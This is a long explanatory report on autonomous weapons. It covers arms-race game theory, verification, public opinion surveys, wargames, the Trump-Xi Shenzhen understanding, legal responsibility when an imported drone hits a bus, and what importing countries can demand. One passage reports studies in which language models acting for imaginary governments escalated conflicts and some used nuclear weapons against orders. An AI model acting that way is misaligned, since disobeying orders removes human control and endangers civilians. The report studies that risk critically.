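| Software makes far more mistakes | 4 | 6 | 7 | Both keep approval |
| Software makes almost no mistakes | 4 | 6 | 0.5 | Both remove approval, at little cost to either |
| Radio links resist jamming | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | Both keep approval |

More reliable software makes the race more likely, though it also makes the result less harmful. A better radio link, however, can produce restraint even if the software gets no worse, because it reduces what an army gains by doing without human approval. A government that wants its rivals to keep humans in the loop might therefore have reason to welcome their progress on links that resist jamming, although its own generals would strongly object.

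Verification matters most when the software makes more mistakes and *c* is 5. If A is certain that D keeps approval, A keeps it too, because it gets 0 by keeping it and −1 by removing it. If A is certain that D has removed approval, A also removes it, because it gets −6 by keeping it and −5 by removing it. When A is unsure, it should keep approval only if it thinks the chance that D has secretly removed it is below (*c* − *g*) / (*l* − *g*). With these values, the limit is (5 − 4) / (6 − 4), or 50%. If *c* were 4.5, it would be 25%. Inspections that brought A's estimate of that chance below the limit would be enough for A to keep approval, and the same is true for D.

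At the starting point, A gains by removing approval even when it is certain that D hasn't, so verification helps only if D would notice and respond. Suppose the payoffs are yearly. If D takes a year to notice and follow, A gains 2 in the first year and loses 2 every year after that. If D takes five years, A's total stays positive until the tenth year. A government that expects a long rivalry and quick discovery therefore has a reason to hold back, but one that may lose a war within months has much less reason to care about the later years.

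The game simplifies the choice to all or nothing. A real army could keep human approval for strikes on lorries and drop it for shooting down missiles. It could also install an autonomous mode and leave it switched off until a war began, so its rival would have to guess its intentions as well as its equipment.

### What a rival can see

Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI has no equivalent of the neutron test inspectors used to verify a 1987 missile treaty. The inspectors had to tell the Soviet SS-20 missile, which the treaty banned, from the SS-25, which it allowed. The two looked identical from outside, but their warheads gave off different patterns of neutrons, which inspectors could measure. By contrast, researchers can't yet examine a neural network and produce evidence about its behaviour that all experts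 would accept.

Checking for human approval is easier in one respect, because the "confirm" lock can be a small piece of ordinary code that an engineer can read. But D would have to let A's inspectors read it, and could replace it after they left. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that full arms control may be premature and that governments could start with *confidence-building measures*, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. For example, two rivals might tell each other which kinds of weapon they allow to attack without approval. Neither could check the other's answer, but a country that lied would be embarrassed if its rival later captured a drone that showed the answer was false.

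A rival can't see whether a drone is set to attack without human approval, so it has to rely on rough signs such as test footage, budgets, wreckage and published rules. A public rule could affect a rival even if soldiers' practice stays the same. If the Pentagon's rewritten directive appears to loosen human control, Chinese planners may assume that American drones will attack without approval, whether or not American commanders ever allow it. A stricter directive would probably reassure them less than a looser one would alarm them, because a government can publish a strict rule and secretly ignore it. This difference is inferred from the game, and nobody has tested it on real military planners.

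### Armies have their own reasons to keep people

The main reply to the race argument is that generals don't want weapons they can't rely on. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The crews were supervising a largely automatic system that had misidentified the friendly aircraft. An army with weapons like this may keep a person approving attacks to protect its own forces, even if its enemy doesn't. In the game, such an army loses more from accidents than from being last to remove the human.

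Soldiers also appear to dislike autonomous weapons more than civilians do. The political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans in 2013 and found that a majority opposed these weapons (*How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons*). Military personnel, veterans and people with relatives in the military were more strongly opposed than the general public, and active-duty troops were the most opposed of all. The survey doesn't prove that reliability was their reason, since they might also have worried about their jobs or honour.

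This reply is good evidence that armies won't remove people merely because they can. Azov's policy that an operator must approve each Hornet strike, although the drone can apparently attack alone, is consistent with it. But image recognition has improved enormously since 2003, and an army that keeps people only because they make fewer mistakes will lose that reason once the software is as reliable. Even before then, an army about to lose a city may accept accidents that it would have refused a year earlier.

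### Would voters object?

Public opposition could slow a race in a democracy, unless the race itself changes public opinion. The political scientist Michael Horowitz tested this in a survey experiment published in 2016. He asked one group of Americans about autonomous weapons without any context. He first told each of the other groups something different about the weapons, such as that they would protect American troops or that they were more effective than the alternatives. Because the groups differed only in what they were told, he could attribute differences in their answers to that information.

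When given no context, respondents tended to oppose the weapons, as in Carpenter's survey. Support rose significantly when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing the weapons, and when the weapons would protect American forces. Many people who object to autonomous weapons in principle may therefore object less once a rival has them. In terms of the game, a government that follows its rival would face less opposition at home than one that moves first.

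In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), a reply on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter argued that Horowitz's experiment used only hypotheticals favourable to autonomous weapons. Horowitz (2016) answered in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* that some respondents had read that they were no more effective than other weapons. He conceded that no group had read that they were worse, and expected that such a description would have increased opposition. He also acknowledged that he had used a convenience sample, which doesn't represent the whole population, and that people who know little about a subject may not have firm opinions to measure.

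*Algorithmic Aversion*, a survey experiment published in 2023, tested three possible reasons for Americans' opposition to autonomous weapons: the weapons might cause accidents, nobody would be responsible for bad outcomes, and being killed by a machine is undignified. Information about accidents mattered most. Attitudes depended significantly on whether respondents believed the weapons made more errors than systems with human operators. There was only limited evidence that concerns about dignity mattered.

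The two experiments suggest that the public does oppose autonomous weapons. That opposition would probably weaken if a rival deployed ones that seemed to work, and would grow after a well-publicized accident. Neither experiment measured what officials would do. Americans' answers may also be a poor guide to opinion in China or Russia, where voters have far less influence on military policy.

### Machines in a crisis

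A race could also make accidental war more likely. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear of "flash wars", in which autonomous weapons on both sides react to each other faster than people can intervene. The usual comparison is with a stock market flash crash, in which trading programs respond to each other's sales and prices collapse within minutes. No authority can halt a battle for both sides the way an exchange can suspend trading.

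*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a wargame at RAND, an American research organization. Players acted for governments in a future East Asian crisis in which China opposed the United States and Japan, and both sides had many autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation the players hadn't intended. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their weapons to signal resolve, so handing control to a machine became a way to threaten the other side.

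The two-by-two game leaves out this use of autonomy as a threat. A state might remove human approval for a few days to frighten its rival, even if the change brought no advantage in combat. The rival might take this as preparation for an attack and remove human approval too. The researchers also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at interpreting signals, particularly an opponent's attempt to calm things down. For example, if a ship turns away to avoid a fight, a person may recognize why, but software programmed to exploit an opening may attack it.

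One wargame can't establish how often this would happen. Its players knew that no one would die, and its designers decided what the machines could do. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) has the same limitations. For its two games, the researchers changed the rules and combat statistics of a commercial tabletop game to add remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles. Such games can show how players use an autonomous vehicle, but whether the vehicle shoots better than a crewed one depends largely on the numbers the researchers gave it.

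A later RAND study found that a single technology typically helps deterrence fail but is rarely the main cause, and that the risk is greatest when several technologies together worsen older sources of conflict. Autonomous drones would probably not start a war between two governments that both wanted peace, but they might leave less time to stop one between governments that already expected an attack.

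Newer experiments replace the human players with language models. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, made decisions for imaginary countries. The models could negotiate trade deals, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, although peaceful actions were more common than violent ones. In a 2025 study, Xu and colleagues tested 12 more recent models and found that some used nuclear weapons against orders. Better reasoning didn't remove the risk.

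These results support the concern about escalation, but only for models that give advice or make decisions at headquarters. They don't apply to a loitering munition that recognizes lorries, because it doesn't decide whether to start a war. The models tested are also several generations old, and the researchers' descriptions of each imaginary crisis may have strongly influenced their responses.

### Fewer soldiers at risk

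Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons could make war more likely even if they never malfunctioned. Governments hesitate to start wars partly because their own soldiers will die and voters will blame them for it. If machines do the fighting, leaders face less political risk when they attack. A government can then invade a weaker country with less opposition at home. It may also risk small clashes with an equally strong rival that it would otherwise have avoided, and one of these could grow into a larger war.

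Better weapons make this problem worse. An autonomous army that kills fewer civilians in each war might still kill more in total if it makes wars more frequent. If a war with soldiers kills 1,000 civilians and a war with machines kills 600, the machines reduce civilian deaths only if they lead to fewer than five wars where there would otherwise have been three. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that a weaker state that can't deter an invader by killing its soldiers may turn to terrorism, assassination and attacks on the invader's civilians.

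Requiring human approval for strikes would do little to change how safely a country can attack. An operator who approves every strike from a bunker is as safe as one who approves none, so remotely piloted drones already reduce the risk to the attacker's soldiers. Removing approval matters mainly because it lets a few operators run a much larger force. Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommend keeping a significant human presence on the battlefield, which is far more demanding than requiring approval, and soldiers' families would probably resist it.

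Evidence from wargames supports only part of their argument. Erik Lin-Greenberg ran experimental games with national security professionals and found that they were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft into danger, but retaliated less when an opponent shot down a drone than when it shot down a crewed aircraft. Uncrewed weapons may therefore make clashes more common but less likely to escalate. It is unclear which effect would be larger outside a game. The war in Ukraine also suggests that machines do not necessarily spare soldiers' lives, since both armies use enormous numbers of drones and still suffer huge losses.

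### A norm that nobody announces

Other countries could adopt a weapons producer's practice even if they don't feel threatened by it. Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023) argue in *Prospects for the global governance of autonomous weapons* that states create norms by designing and using weapons, as well as by negotiating. If major powers repeatedly use weapons that leave an operator little to decide, other governments may come to regard this as normal. The study focuses on China, Russia and the United States, which are among the largest developers of such weapons.

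Bode and colleagues' best evidence comes from air defence systems, which armies have been automating for decades. Operators of these systems often choose from targets the system proposes, or have limited time to veto an attack. Bode and colleagues argue that operators often don't understand how the system picks targets, or don't know enough about the situation to question its choice, yet governments still describe them as in control. The standard for human control has fallen, although no government has announced a lower one.

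Designers may define a target broadly in a weapon's library so that the weapon misses fewer enemy vehicles, but the definition will then also fit more harmless vehicles. Anyone who copies the design also copies this choice, perhaps unknowingly.

This account explains how a producer's habits could influence a country that neither buys its weapons nor expects to fight it, but it is harder to prove than the race argument. Many countries may have automated their air defence because missiles arrive quickly, not because they saw others do it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to find armies that lowered their standard without a technical reason. States can also reject a norm that the major powers practise, as many do when they call for regulation at the United Nations.

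### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Rivals can end a race most directly by agreeing to stop. President Trump and President Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement that seemed to cover human control. He told CNBC that both leaders thought "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI.

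In the same interview, Bessent also described the agreement more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A single drone attacking a lorry involves a military decision but is hardly a major operation. Under the narrower version, a general could order an offensive and then let thousands of drones choose their own targets. Even the broader version requires only that a person be "involved", which might mean choosing the search area before launch.

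China's account is even vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control". It says Xi urged this, not that the leaders agreed to it, and does not mention weapons or military decisions. On the day of the meeting, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global rules for AI.

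An earlier agreement had firmer support. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House said so in a written statement and an official Chinese summary echoed it, according to a Reuters report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. This was easier to accept because neither government wanted a machine to make that decision. An agreement on drones would be harder to reach, since both armies may expect to gain by removing the human.

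Two months before Shenzhen, the two governments had agreed in writing to some modest measures. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. None of this limits autonomous weapons, but the incident channel could be useful after an accident. If an American drone attacked a Chinese ship without orders, American officials could use the channel to explain this before China retaliated, though it would help only if China believed them.

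The promise, as Bessent described it, gives neither country much reason to change its weapons, because it has no definition of human involvement, no way to check compliance and no consequence for breaking it. Its value is mostly political, since a government that later defended letting a machine start a war would have to explain what had changed. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could settle whether the promise covers individual attacks or only the order to begin an operation.

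## Who is legally responsible when an imported weapon hits the wrong target?

The state whose army fires an imported weapon bears most of the legal responsibility for what the weapon hits. The state that produced the weapon is rarely responsible unless it knew, or had good reason to expect, that the buyer would break the law. Individuals seldom face prosecution for an honest mistake. Victims have little chance of winning damages from the manufacturer.

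Suppose state B is again at war with state C and using loitering munitions from a company in state A. The drones have the mode that attacks without confirmation when the radio link fails, and the manual allows its use in daylight and light wind. One January morning, B's crew sends a drone to search a road that C's army uses for supplies. The link fails, the software labels a bus as a military lorry, and the drone hits it, killing fourteen passengers. The crew followed the manual throughout. The company's tests had shown that the software often mistakes buses with snow on their roofs for lorries, but the company never told B.

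### The state that fired the drone

The law of war has three main rules on attacks. *Distinction* requires B's forces to direct attacks only at military targets. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. *Precaution* requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify a target and limit civilian harm, and to call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

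All three rules depend on what B's forces knew or could have found out beforehand, so the deaths do not by themselves prove a violation. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, gives the example of a soldier who fires blindly into a wood after hearing a rustle. This is probably an indiscriminate attack, but probably not if the soldier is crossing enemy territory and intelligence reports have warned of an ambush from that wood. Similarly, B has a better defence if it had good reason to expect military traffic on the road that morning.

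The mix of traffic can matter more than the software's advertised accuracy. Suppose the software flags 90% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones, and the drones attack everything it flags. If half of the 1,000 vehicles on a road near the front are military, the software flags 450 military vehicles and 10 civilian ones, so about 2% of the strikes hit civilians. If only 50 in 1,000 vehicles on a highway are military, it flags 45 military vehicles and 19 civilian ones, so about 30% of the strikes hit civilians. A commander who used the drone on both roads because the manual allowed it would struggle to show that he had taken every feasible precaution.

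Governments disagree about whether precautions also require someone to be able to stop the drone after launch. Boulanin and colleagues report that some states infer this requirement from the duty to call off an attack on a civilian target. On that view, B broke the law when it let the drone keep hunting without a link. Other states reply that this reading could outlaw ordinary missiles that nobody can recall, and that the duty covers only what is feasible at the time. For them, B's choice of road matters more than the lost link. They would still have to explain how long a commander's judgment stays valid, since a road that is empty at dawn may have buses on it later in the morning.

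If B's forces broke any of these rules, B is responsible as a state, even if the breach was not serious enough to be a crime. B can also be responsible for failing to act, for example by not training its crews properly. The manual does not excuse B, because a manufacturer can't change B's duties under the law of war.

B's best defence is that the strike was a *true accident*, which nobody acting for B could reasonably have foreseen. Some states and lawyers think such accidents generally don't make a state responsible. B could say it had never heard of the problem with snow. C would answer that B could have discovered it by flying the drone over a few buses in winter. The outcome may therefore depend on what B did before putting the drone into service.

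### What B had to check before it bought the drone

If B is a party to Additional Protocol I, Article 36 requires it to review the drone's legality. Buchan stresses that a buyer must do its own review rather than simply rely on the manufacturer's assurances or another government's approval. The buyer may plan to use the weapon in a way its makers never considered. Fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons, although more than 170 have joined the protocol. Others may do so secretly, but many importers probably have no procedure.

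States outside the protocol may have a narrower duty. The United States denies that customary law requires reviews. Israel calls them the best way to ensure that a state uses only lawful weapons, but does not call them a customary duty. The Red Cross thinks the requirement also follows from the Geneva Conventions, which almost every state has joined. Buchan argues that the conventions do require a check before soldiers use a weapon, but not at every stage of its development.

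B's reviewers need to know what the drone's sensors can see, what images the company used to train the software, and how often the software failed in tests. As Boulanin and colleagues note, states that make weapons have an advantage here over states that only import them. The company may consider its training data a trade secret, and A's military may have classified the test results. Training images and source code may also need their own export licence, so A could approve the sale of a weapon but forbid the export of the information B needs to review it.

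Some states and experts think the manufacturer's documents can be enough for a review. Others, including the Red Cross, recommend independent evidence, which is expensive to collect. For example, B could fly drones without warheads over parked buses and record how the software classifies them. If it made no mistakes on 60 buses, B could be 95% confident only that the error rate was below about 5%. To lower that limit to 1%, B would need about 300 buses without a mistake. Even then, the result would apply only to buses and weather like those in the test, so if B did all its testing in July, the result might not hold in other seasons.

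Good test results can also mislead reviewers if nobody can explain how the software reached them. Buchan warns that a system may have separated soldiers from civilians in tests partly by luck. An enemy may also trick the software, for example by altering a school bus so that the system identifies it as a military vehicle.

There is no agreed level of accuracy that a weapon must reach to pass review. Reviewers told Boulanin and colleagues that they could not say in general whether a weapon that misidentifies its target 5% of the time should pass. Some experts would compare the software with human soldiers, while others would hold it to a higher standard. Reviewers can also approve a weapon with conditions. Buchan imagines an armed robotic vehicle that recognizes civilians well at low speed in good weather but badly at high speed on rough ground. The reviewer could give commanders a checklist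 based on those results. B's reviewers could likewise allow the unconfirmed mode only on roads closed to civilians, or ban it.

A's secrecy does not remove B's duty. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that it would most likely be unlawful to use an autonomous weapon whose effects the user can't sufficiently foresee. If B could not get the data or run its own tests, it should have set strict conditions on the drone's use or left it in storage. This puts a heavy burden on a poor country at war, which may have no other drones.

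### Does a software update need a new review?

Six months after delivery, the company sends B an update. Buchan thinks a new review is necessary only after a *material change*, one that significantly alters how the weapon works or what it does. A lighter airframe that saves fuel would not count, but a modification by users that lets cyber defence software attack enemy networks would. Australia's official guide goes further and calls for legal review throughout an autonomous weapon's life, including while it is in service.

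An update to target recognition is harder to classify. Some states and experts would require a new review if the update changes the weapon's behaviour in a way that affects compliance with the law of war, but B may not know whether it does. An update could reduce total errors and still make the software worse at recognizing buses. Suppose the old version wrongly flags 20 of 1,000 vans and 20 of 1,000 buses, and the new version wrongly flags 5 vans and 30 buses. The company could truthfully advertise fewer errors, because the total falls from 40 to 35, even though buses would be in more danger.

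The sensible approach is to treat any change to target recognition as material until tests show otherwise. B could keep the recordings from its first trials and run each new version on them, which would be much cheaper than a full review. If the weapon is American, the Pentagon may have to repeat its review after such a change, but its directive does not entitle a foreign buyer to the results.

New information can also make a review necessary even if the software hasn't changed. According to Boulanin and colleagues, states generally accept that they should review a weapon again when they learn something new about its performance. The bus strike gave B such information. If B keeps using the drone in snow without investigating, it will find it much harder to call another such strike an accident.

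### The state that sold the drone

A's main duties as an exporter come from *The Arms Trade Treaty* (United Nations, 2013), which took effect in December 2014. Article 6 forbids a transfer if the exporting state knows, when it authorizes the transfer, that the buyer would use the weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity, attacks directed against civilians or other war crimes. A would not violate this rule by selling a drone that later misidentified a bus as a lorry. Switzerland and Liechtenstein interpret "knowledge" somewhat more broadly, to include reliable information that gives substantial grounds to expect such crimes.

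If Article 6 doesn't forbid the sale, Article 7 requires A to assess whether B could use the drones to commit or facilitate serious violations of the law of war. A must refuse if it finds an "overriding risk" after considering ways to reduce it. Switzerland and Liechtenstein take "overriding" to mean that a violation is more likely than not. New Zealand refuses if the risk is "substantial". European Union members have a separate rule against exports that carry a "clear risk", according to the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026). If officials put the chance of serious violations at 30%, they could approve the sale under the Swiss reading but might have to refuse it under New Zealand's.

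The treaty does not mention human control, but A's officials can consider it under Article 7. If they fear that B will use the drones carelessly on busy roads, they could ask for a "confirm" lock to reduce the risk. They could also tell B about the snow. If B asks about the export authorization, A must provide "appropriate information", but only as far as A's own laws and policies allow. This doesn't give B a right to the company's test results.

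It is unclear whether the Arms Trade Treaty covers every drone. The treaty lists eight categories of weapon, including combat aircraft, missiles and small arms, and takes the minimum definitions of most of them from an older UN register. *ATT Scope* (2026), a statement by the campaign coalition Control Arms, warns that autonomous weapons and some uncrewed systems may fall outside the treaty, depending on how each state interprets it. The register covers uncrewed systems that fit its categories, but its missile category generally starts at a range of 25 kilometres, which some small loitering munitions can't reach. The treaty covers parts only when the exporter sends them in a form that allows the buyer to assemble a listed weapon, so it probably doesn't cover targeting software sold separately. *Reviewing the Arms Trade Treaty*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), says the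 treaty's members have no mechanism for examining these questions as technology changes.

Several of the most important drone producers have not joined the Arms Trade Treaty. The United Nations' *Arms Trade Treaty* status list shows that the United States, Israel, Turkey, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates have signed but not ratified it, that Russia, India and Iran have not signed, and that China, South Korea, Britain, Germany and Japan are parties. The United States announced in 2019 that it would not become a party, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. *Arms Trade Treaty Status of Participation* (Solmirano, 2026) lists 118 parties. They include 33 of the 50 largest arms exporters, but those 33 account for less than half of the top 50's exports. UN arms embargoes, by contrast, bind every UN member, so UN experts could find that Turkey had acted illegally by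 delivering the Kargu-2 to Libya.

### The duty to ensure respect

Producer states outside the Arms Trade Treaty still have duties under the Geneva Conventions. Article 1 of all four conventions requires states to "respect and to ensure respect" for them. Buchan argues that a state must therefore do everything possible to make everyone under its jurisdiction comply with the law of war, including by stopping companies from supplying weapons that can't comply. A therefore has duties concerning its own drone company, whoever the customer is. But the hypothetical drone can be used lawfully on some roads, so A probably would not have had to block the sale under this duty.

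Governments disagree about whether A must also try to make B comply. The Red Cross says in its 2016 commentary on the First Geneva Convention that A must, and that A should not supply weapons if facts or past patterns lead it to expect violations. The United States rejects this reading. In April 2024, the International Court of Justice gave the Red Cross's reading some support in Nicaragua's case against Germany. The court declined to order Germany to stop exporting arms to Israel, but it reminded all states of their duty to avoid the risk that weapons they transfer might be used to violate the conventions.

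National courts can enforce such duties. In February 2024 a Dutch appeal court ordered the government to stop exporting F-35 parts to Israel because it saw a clear risk that Israel would use the aircraft in serious violations of the law of war. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in October 2025 that the decision on exports belonged to the government, but it required the government to reassess the 2016 licence. The Arms Trade Treaty only "encourages" states to reassess a licence when they learn something new.

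### Can the seller be complicit?

Under Article 16 of the rules on state responsibility, a state is responsible for aiding another state's wrongful act if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also be wrongful if the aiding state committed it. The rules, drafted by the UN's International Law Commission in 2001, are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice has treated Article 16 as customary law, so it also applies to states outside the Arms Trade Treaty.

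A is complicit only if B acted wrongfully, so A is not complicit if the bus strike was a true accident. Lawyers also disagree about what A must have known or intended. The text requires knowledge, but the commission's commentary adds that the state must give its help with a view to facilitating the wrongful act. If the rule required that purpose, complicity would be very hard to prove, because few arms exporters want their customers to hit the wrong target.

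A's position weakens if the strikes continue. Suppose B's drones hit four more buses that winter and UN investigators publish the details. B doesn't change its orders or test the software, and A keeps sending drones and target data.

| Rule | What A must know or expect | After the first bus | After the fifth bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms Trade Treaty, Article 6 | That B would use the drones for listed crimes | No breach | Probably none, unless A knows that B is attacking civilians deliberately |
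| Arms Trade Treaty, Article 7 | An overriding risk of serious violations | Probably no breach, though less clear if A's officials knew about the snow | New licences are hard to justify |
| Duty to ensure respect | Disputed; for the Red Cross, an expectation based on facts or past patterns | Weak case | Strong case on the Red Cross's reading, none on the American one |
| Article 16 on state responsibility | The circumstances of B's wrongful act, and perhaps a purpose of helping | Very weak case | Plausible if knowledge is enough, weak if purpose is necessary |

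These rules do most to restrain a producer that keeps supplying a buyer after a pattern of strikes on the wrong targets has emerged, but they do little for the victims of the first strike.

### The crew, the commander and the engineers

For most war crimes, the International Criminal Court's statute requires intent and knowledge, so a prosecutor must prove more than that a faulty drone killed a civilian. B's operator thought the drone would attack lorries. Her commander chose a road that C's army used. The engineers in A wanted their software to recognize buses correctly, and most of them may never have heard of B's war.

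According to Boulanin and colleagues, civilian deaths from autonomous weapons are more likely to result from failure to take precautions than from deliberate attacks on civilians. The law of war gives no clear basis for treating that failure as a war crime by itself. Additional Protocol I covers certain attacks carried out "wilfully", but states disagree about whether this includes recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. If it does, a prosecutor could charge a commander who had read reports of two earlier mistakes and still sent the drone out in snow. An engineer who hid the test results might also be at risk, though the prosecutor would have to connect hiding them to a particular strike months or years later.

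Ordinary weapons raise the same problem. In October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for a Taliban-held building. The US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, on the grounds that nobody had intended to hit a hospital.

People who make or license exported weapons are even harder to prosecute. After a 2016 air strike killed a family of six in Yemen, investigators found part of a bomb made by the Italian company RWM Italia. Human rights groups filed a criminal complaint against the company's managers and Italian licensing officials. A judge in Rome closed the case in 2023, although the groups say the judge accepted that the officials had violated the Arms Trade Treaty.

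### What can the families claim?

The International Criminal Court can't try companies, so the families' best hope against the manufacturer may be a civil suit. They could argue that the company sold a defective product or failed to warn about snow. The hidden test results would be strong evidence if a court made the company hand them over.

American precedent suggests that a suit over a mistaken strike would face serious obstacles. In 1988 the crew of the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes*, which had the partly automated Aegis air defence system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the US government and companies that had helped build Aegis. A federal appeals court dismissed the claims in 1992 because American law bars suits against the government over wartime combat. The court extended that protection to the companies.

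The Aegis ruling concerned American forces, but exporters have also avoided liability. In 2007 the same court dismissed a suit against Caterpillar, whose bulldozers the Israeli army had used to demolish Palestinian homes. The US government had paid for the bulldozers, and the court did not want to judge American foreign policy. This defence would be weaker for a company that sold drones directly to B without US government money.

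The families could sue B in its own courts if B's law allows it, but an enemy's citizens may have little chance there in wartime. Courts in other countries usually can't hear claims about B's military operations, because states have immunity. C can demand compensation from B on the families' behalf, often as part of a peace settlement. Governments sometimes pay without accepting responsibility, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to relatives of the Iranians who died on the airliner.

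B may have the easiest claim. If the contract promised a certain accuracy and the drone fell short, B could demand its money back. B, the state that killed the passengers, might then recover something from the manufacturer even if their families could not.

### Does existing law leave a gap?

GIGA argues that when a weapon guided by learning software hits the wrong target, no single person knows or controls enough to deserve the blame. Programmers can't predict how the software will behave in battle, commanders don't understand how it makes decisions, and manufacturers may know little about where armies use it. Importing the weapon makes this worse, because the people who understand the software and the people who choose where to use it work for different governments.

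Defenders of existing law can reply that B's responsibility doesn't depend on finding one guilty person. Somebody acting for B must have failed in a duty, but that could be the official who skipped the review or the officer who gave the crews a day's training. In 2019 the Geneva experts agreed that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability can't pass to machines. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025) reports that the experts did not agree on whether this required new rules.

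GIGA's argument about legal reviews is less convincing evidence of a gap. GIGA says a review before deployment means little if a weapon keeps learning in the field, and Lundgren and Wood think such weapons almost certainly can't pass the testing armies need to do before using them. But if a weapon can't pass, existing law already gives B a reason not to use it. GIGA also acknowledges that reviewers can, in principle, properly assess software that stops learning before deployment, like the software in the drone that hit the bus.

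The gap in criminal law is more serious. Kunduz shows that people already escape prosecution for honest mistakes with ordinary weapons. As software takes over more targeting decisions, a larger share of civilian deaths may come from mistakes that a prosecutor cannot link to anyone's intent. States could close part of this gap without a new treaty by agreeing that "wilfully" includes recklessness.

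When an imported weapon hits the wrong target, a lack of evidence may make it harder to assign responsibility than gaps in the law do. B has the control station's records, A's company has the training data and test results, and C's investigators have the wreckage. A and B could each blame the other for the strike on the bus, and an outside court might never see enough evidence to decide between them.

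Some experts therefore want *strict liability*, under which B would have to pay for the bus even if nobody had been at fault. The families would no longer have to prove what B could have foreseen, and B would have a financial reason to keep its drones away from roads with civilian traffic. But states would have to accept this rule, and those that use autonomous weapons most would expect to pay the most. An importer would also have to pay for harm caused by defects the manufacturer had hidden, unless its contract let it recover the money.

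## What can countries that do not make these weapons do?

An importing country has the most influence over a weapon before it signs the contract, when it can still request and pay for a mode that requires human approval. It can also build some weapons itself, limit what allied forces do from its territory, or push for international rules. Of these options, only international rules could affect weapons in enemy hands. In November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to draw up such rules but did not agree on whether they would be binding.

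### What to ask for before buying

If a country buys loitering munitions from a foreign company and wants a person to approve every strike, the contract should include a requirement that the country's own technicians can test. For example, it could say that if they cut the radio link in flight, the drone must not dive at anything an operator has not already marked. A clause promising "meaningful human control" would be hard to enforce, because the two sides could argue for years about what it meant.

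| What B asks for | What it helps prevent | Why the company may resist | How B can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A "confirm" lock that stays on when the link fails | Strikes nobody approved | It has to maintain another version | Trials with the link cut |
| All test results, including failures | Surprises, such as software that mistakes snowy buses for lorries | Trade secrets and A's export rules on data | B's own trials |
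| The right to delay or reverse an update | Unnoticed changes in what the software recognizes | It has to support old versions | Running each version on the same recordings |
| Records of what the software proposed and who approved it | Disputes about who chose a target | The records may expose faults | Reading them after exercises |

B also has to decide who can remove the lock. If the company keeps the encryption keys, B's soldiers can't easily remove it, but B depends on the company whenever something goes wrong. If every brigade has the keys, a commander who is losing a battle can remove the lock in minutes. B's defence ministry could hold the keys instead, so that the government would at least be the one deciding whether to remove it.

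B needs updates to recognize new enemy vehicles, so it can't simply refuse them. It could ask to receive them a few weeks early, test them, and go back to the previous version if the new one is worse at recognizing buses.

How much control a buyer gets over a weapon's software depends on its bargaining power. Britain put about $2 billion into developing the F-35 fighter, and in 2006 its procurement minister threatened to pull out unless the United States shared enough technology for Britain to operate the aircraft independently. The two governments reached an agreement that December. In 2009, however, the Pentagon's F-35 office said that no foreign partner would get the aircraft's source code, which left even Britain, a rich and close ally, without full control of the software. Israel had contributed far less to the development but won permission to install some of its own electronic systems,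 so money was evidently not the only thing that counted.

A small country buying alone is in a much worse position. Suppose adding and testing the lock costs the company $5 million. If B orders 500 drones, that adds $10,000 to the price of each, more than the price of a Hornet. If ten countries with the same requirements order 1,000 each, it adds only $500 per drone. Neighbours that can't afford a weapons industry could still write one specification together and refuse to buy anything that doesn't meet it.

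Joint buying takes time, which a country under attack doesn't have. But B can always make its own deployment rule, whatever the contract says, as Azov did with the Hornet. Such a rule takes little effort to write, although officers have to check the control station's records to know whether crews follow it.

### Making weapons at home

A country that writes its own targeting software can decide whether the software waits for approval, but it may still be subject to other countries' rules if it imports the parts. Turkey's TB2 drone used a Canadian camera to find and mark targets. Canada suspended exports of the camera in October 2020, during the war over Nagorno-Karabakh, and cancelled the licences in April 2021 after concluding that Azerbaijan's use of the cameras there broke assurances Turkey had given. A Turkish company, Aselsan, supplied a replacement. Turkey could replace the camera because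 it already had a large electronics industry, which most importers lack.

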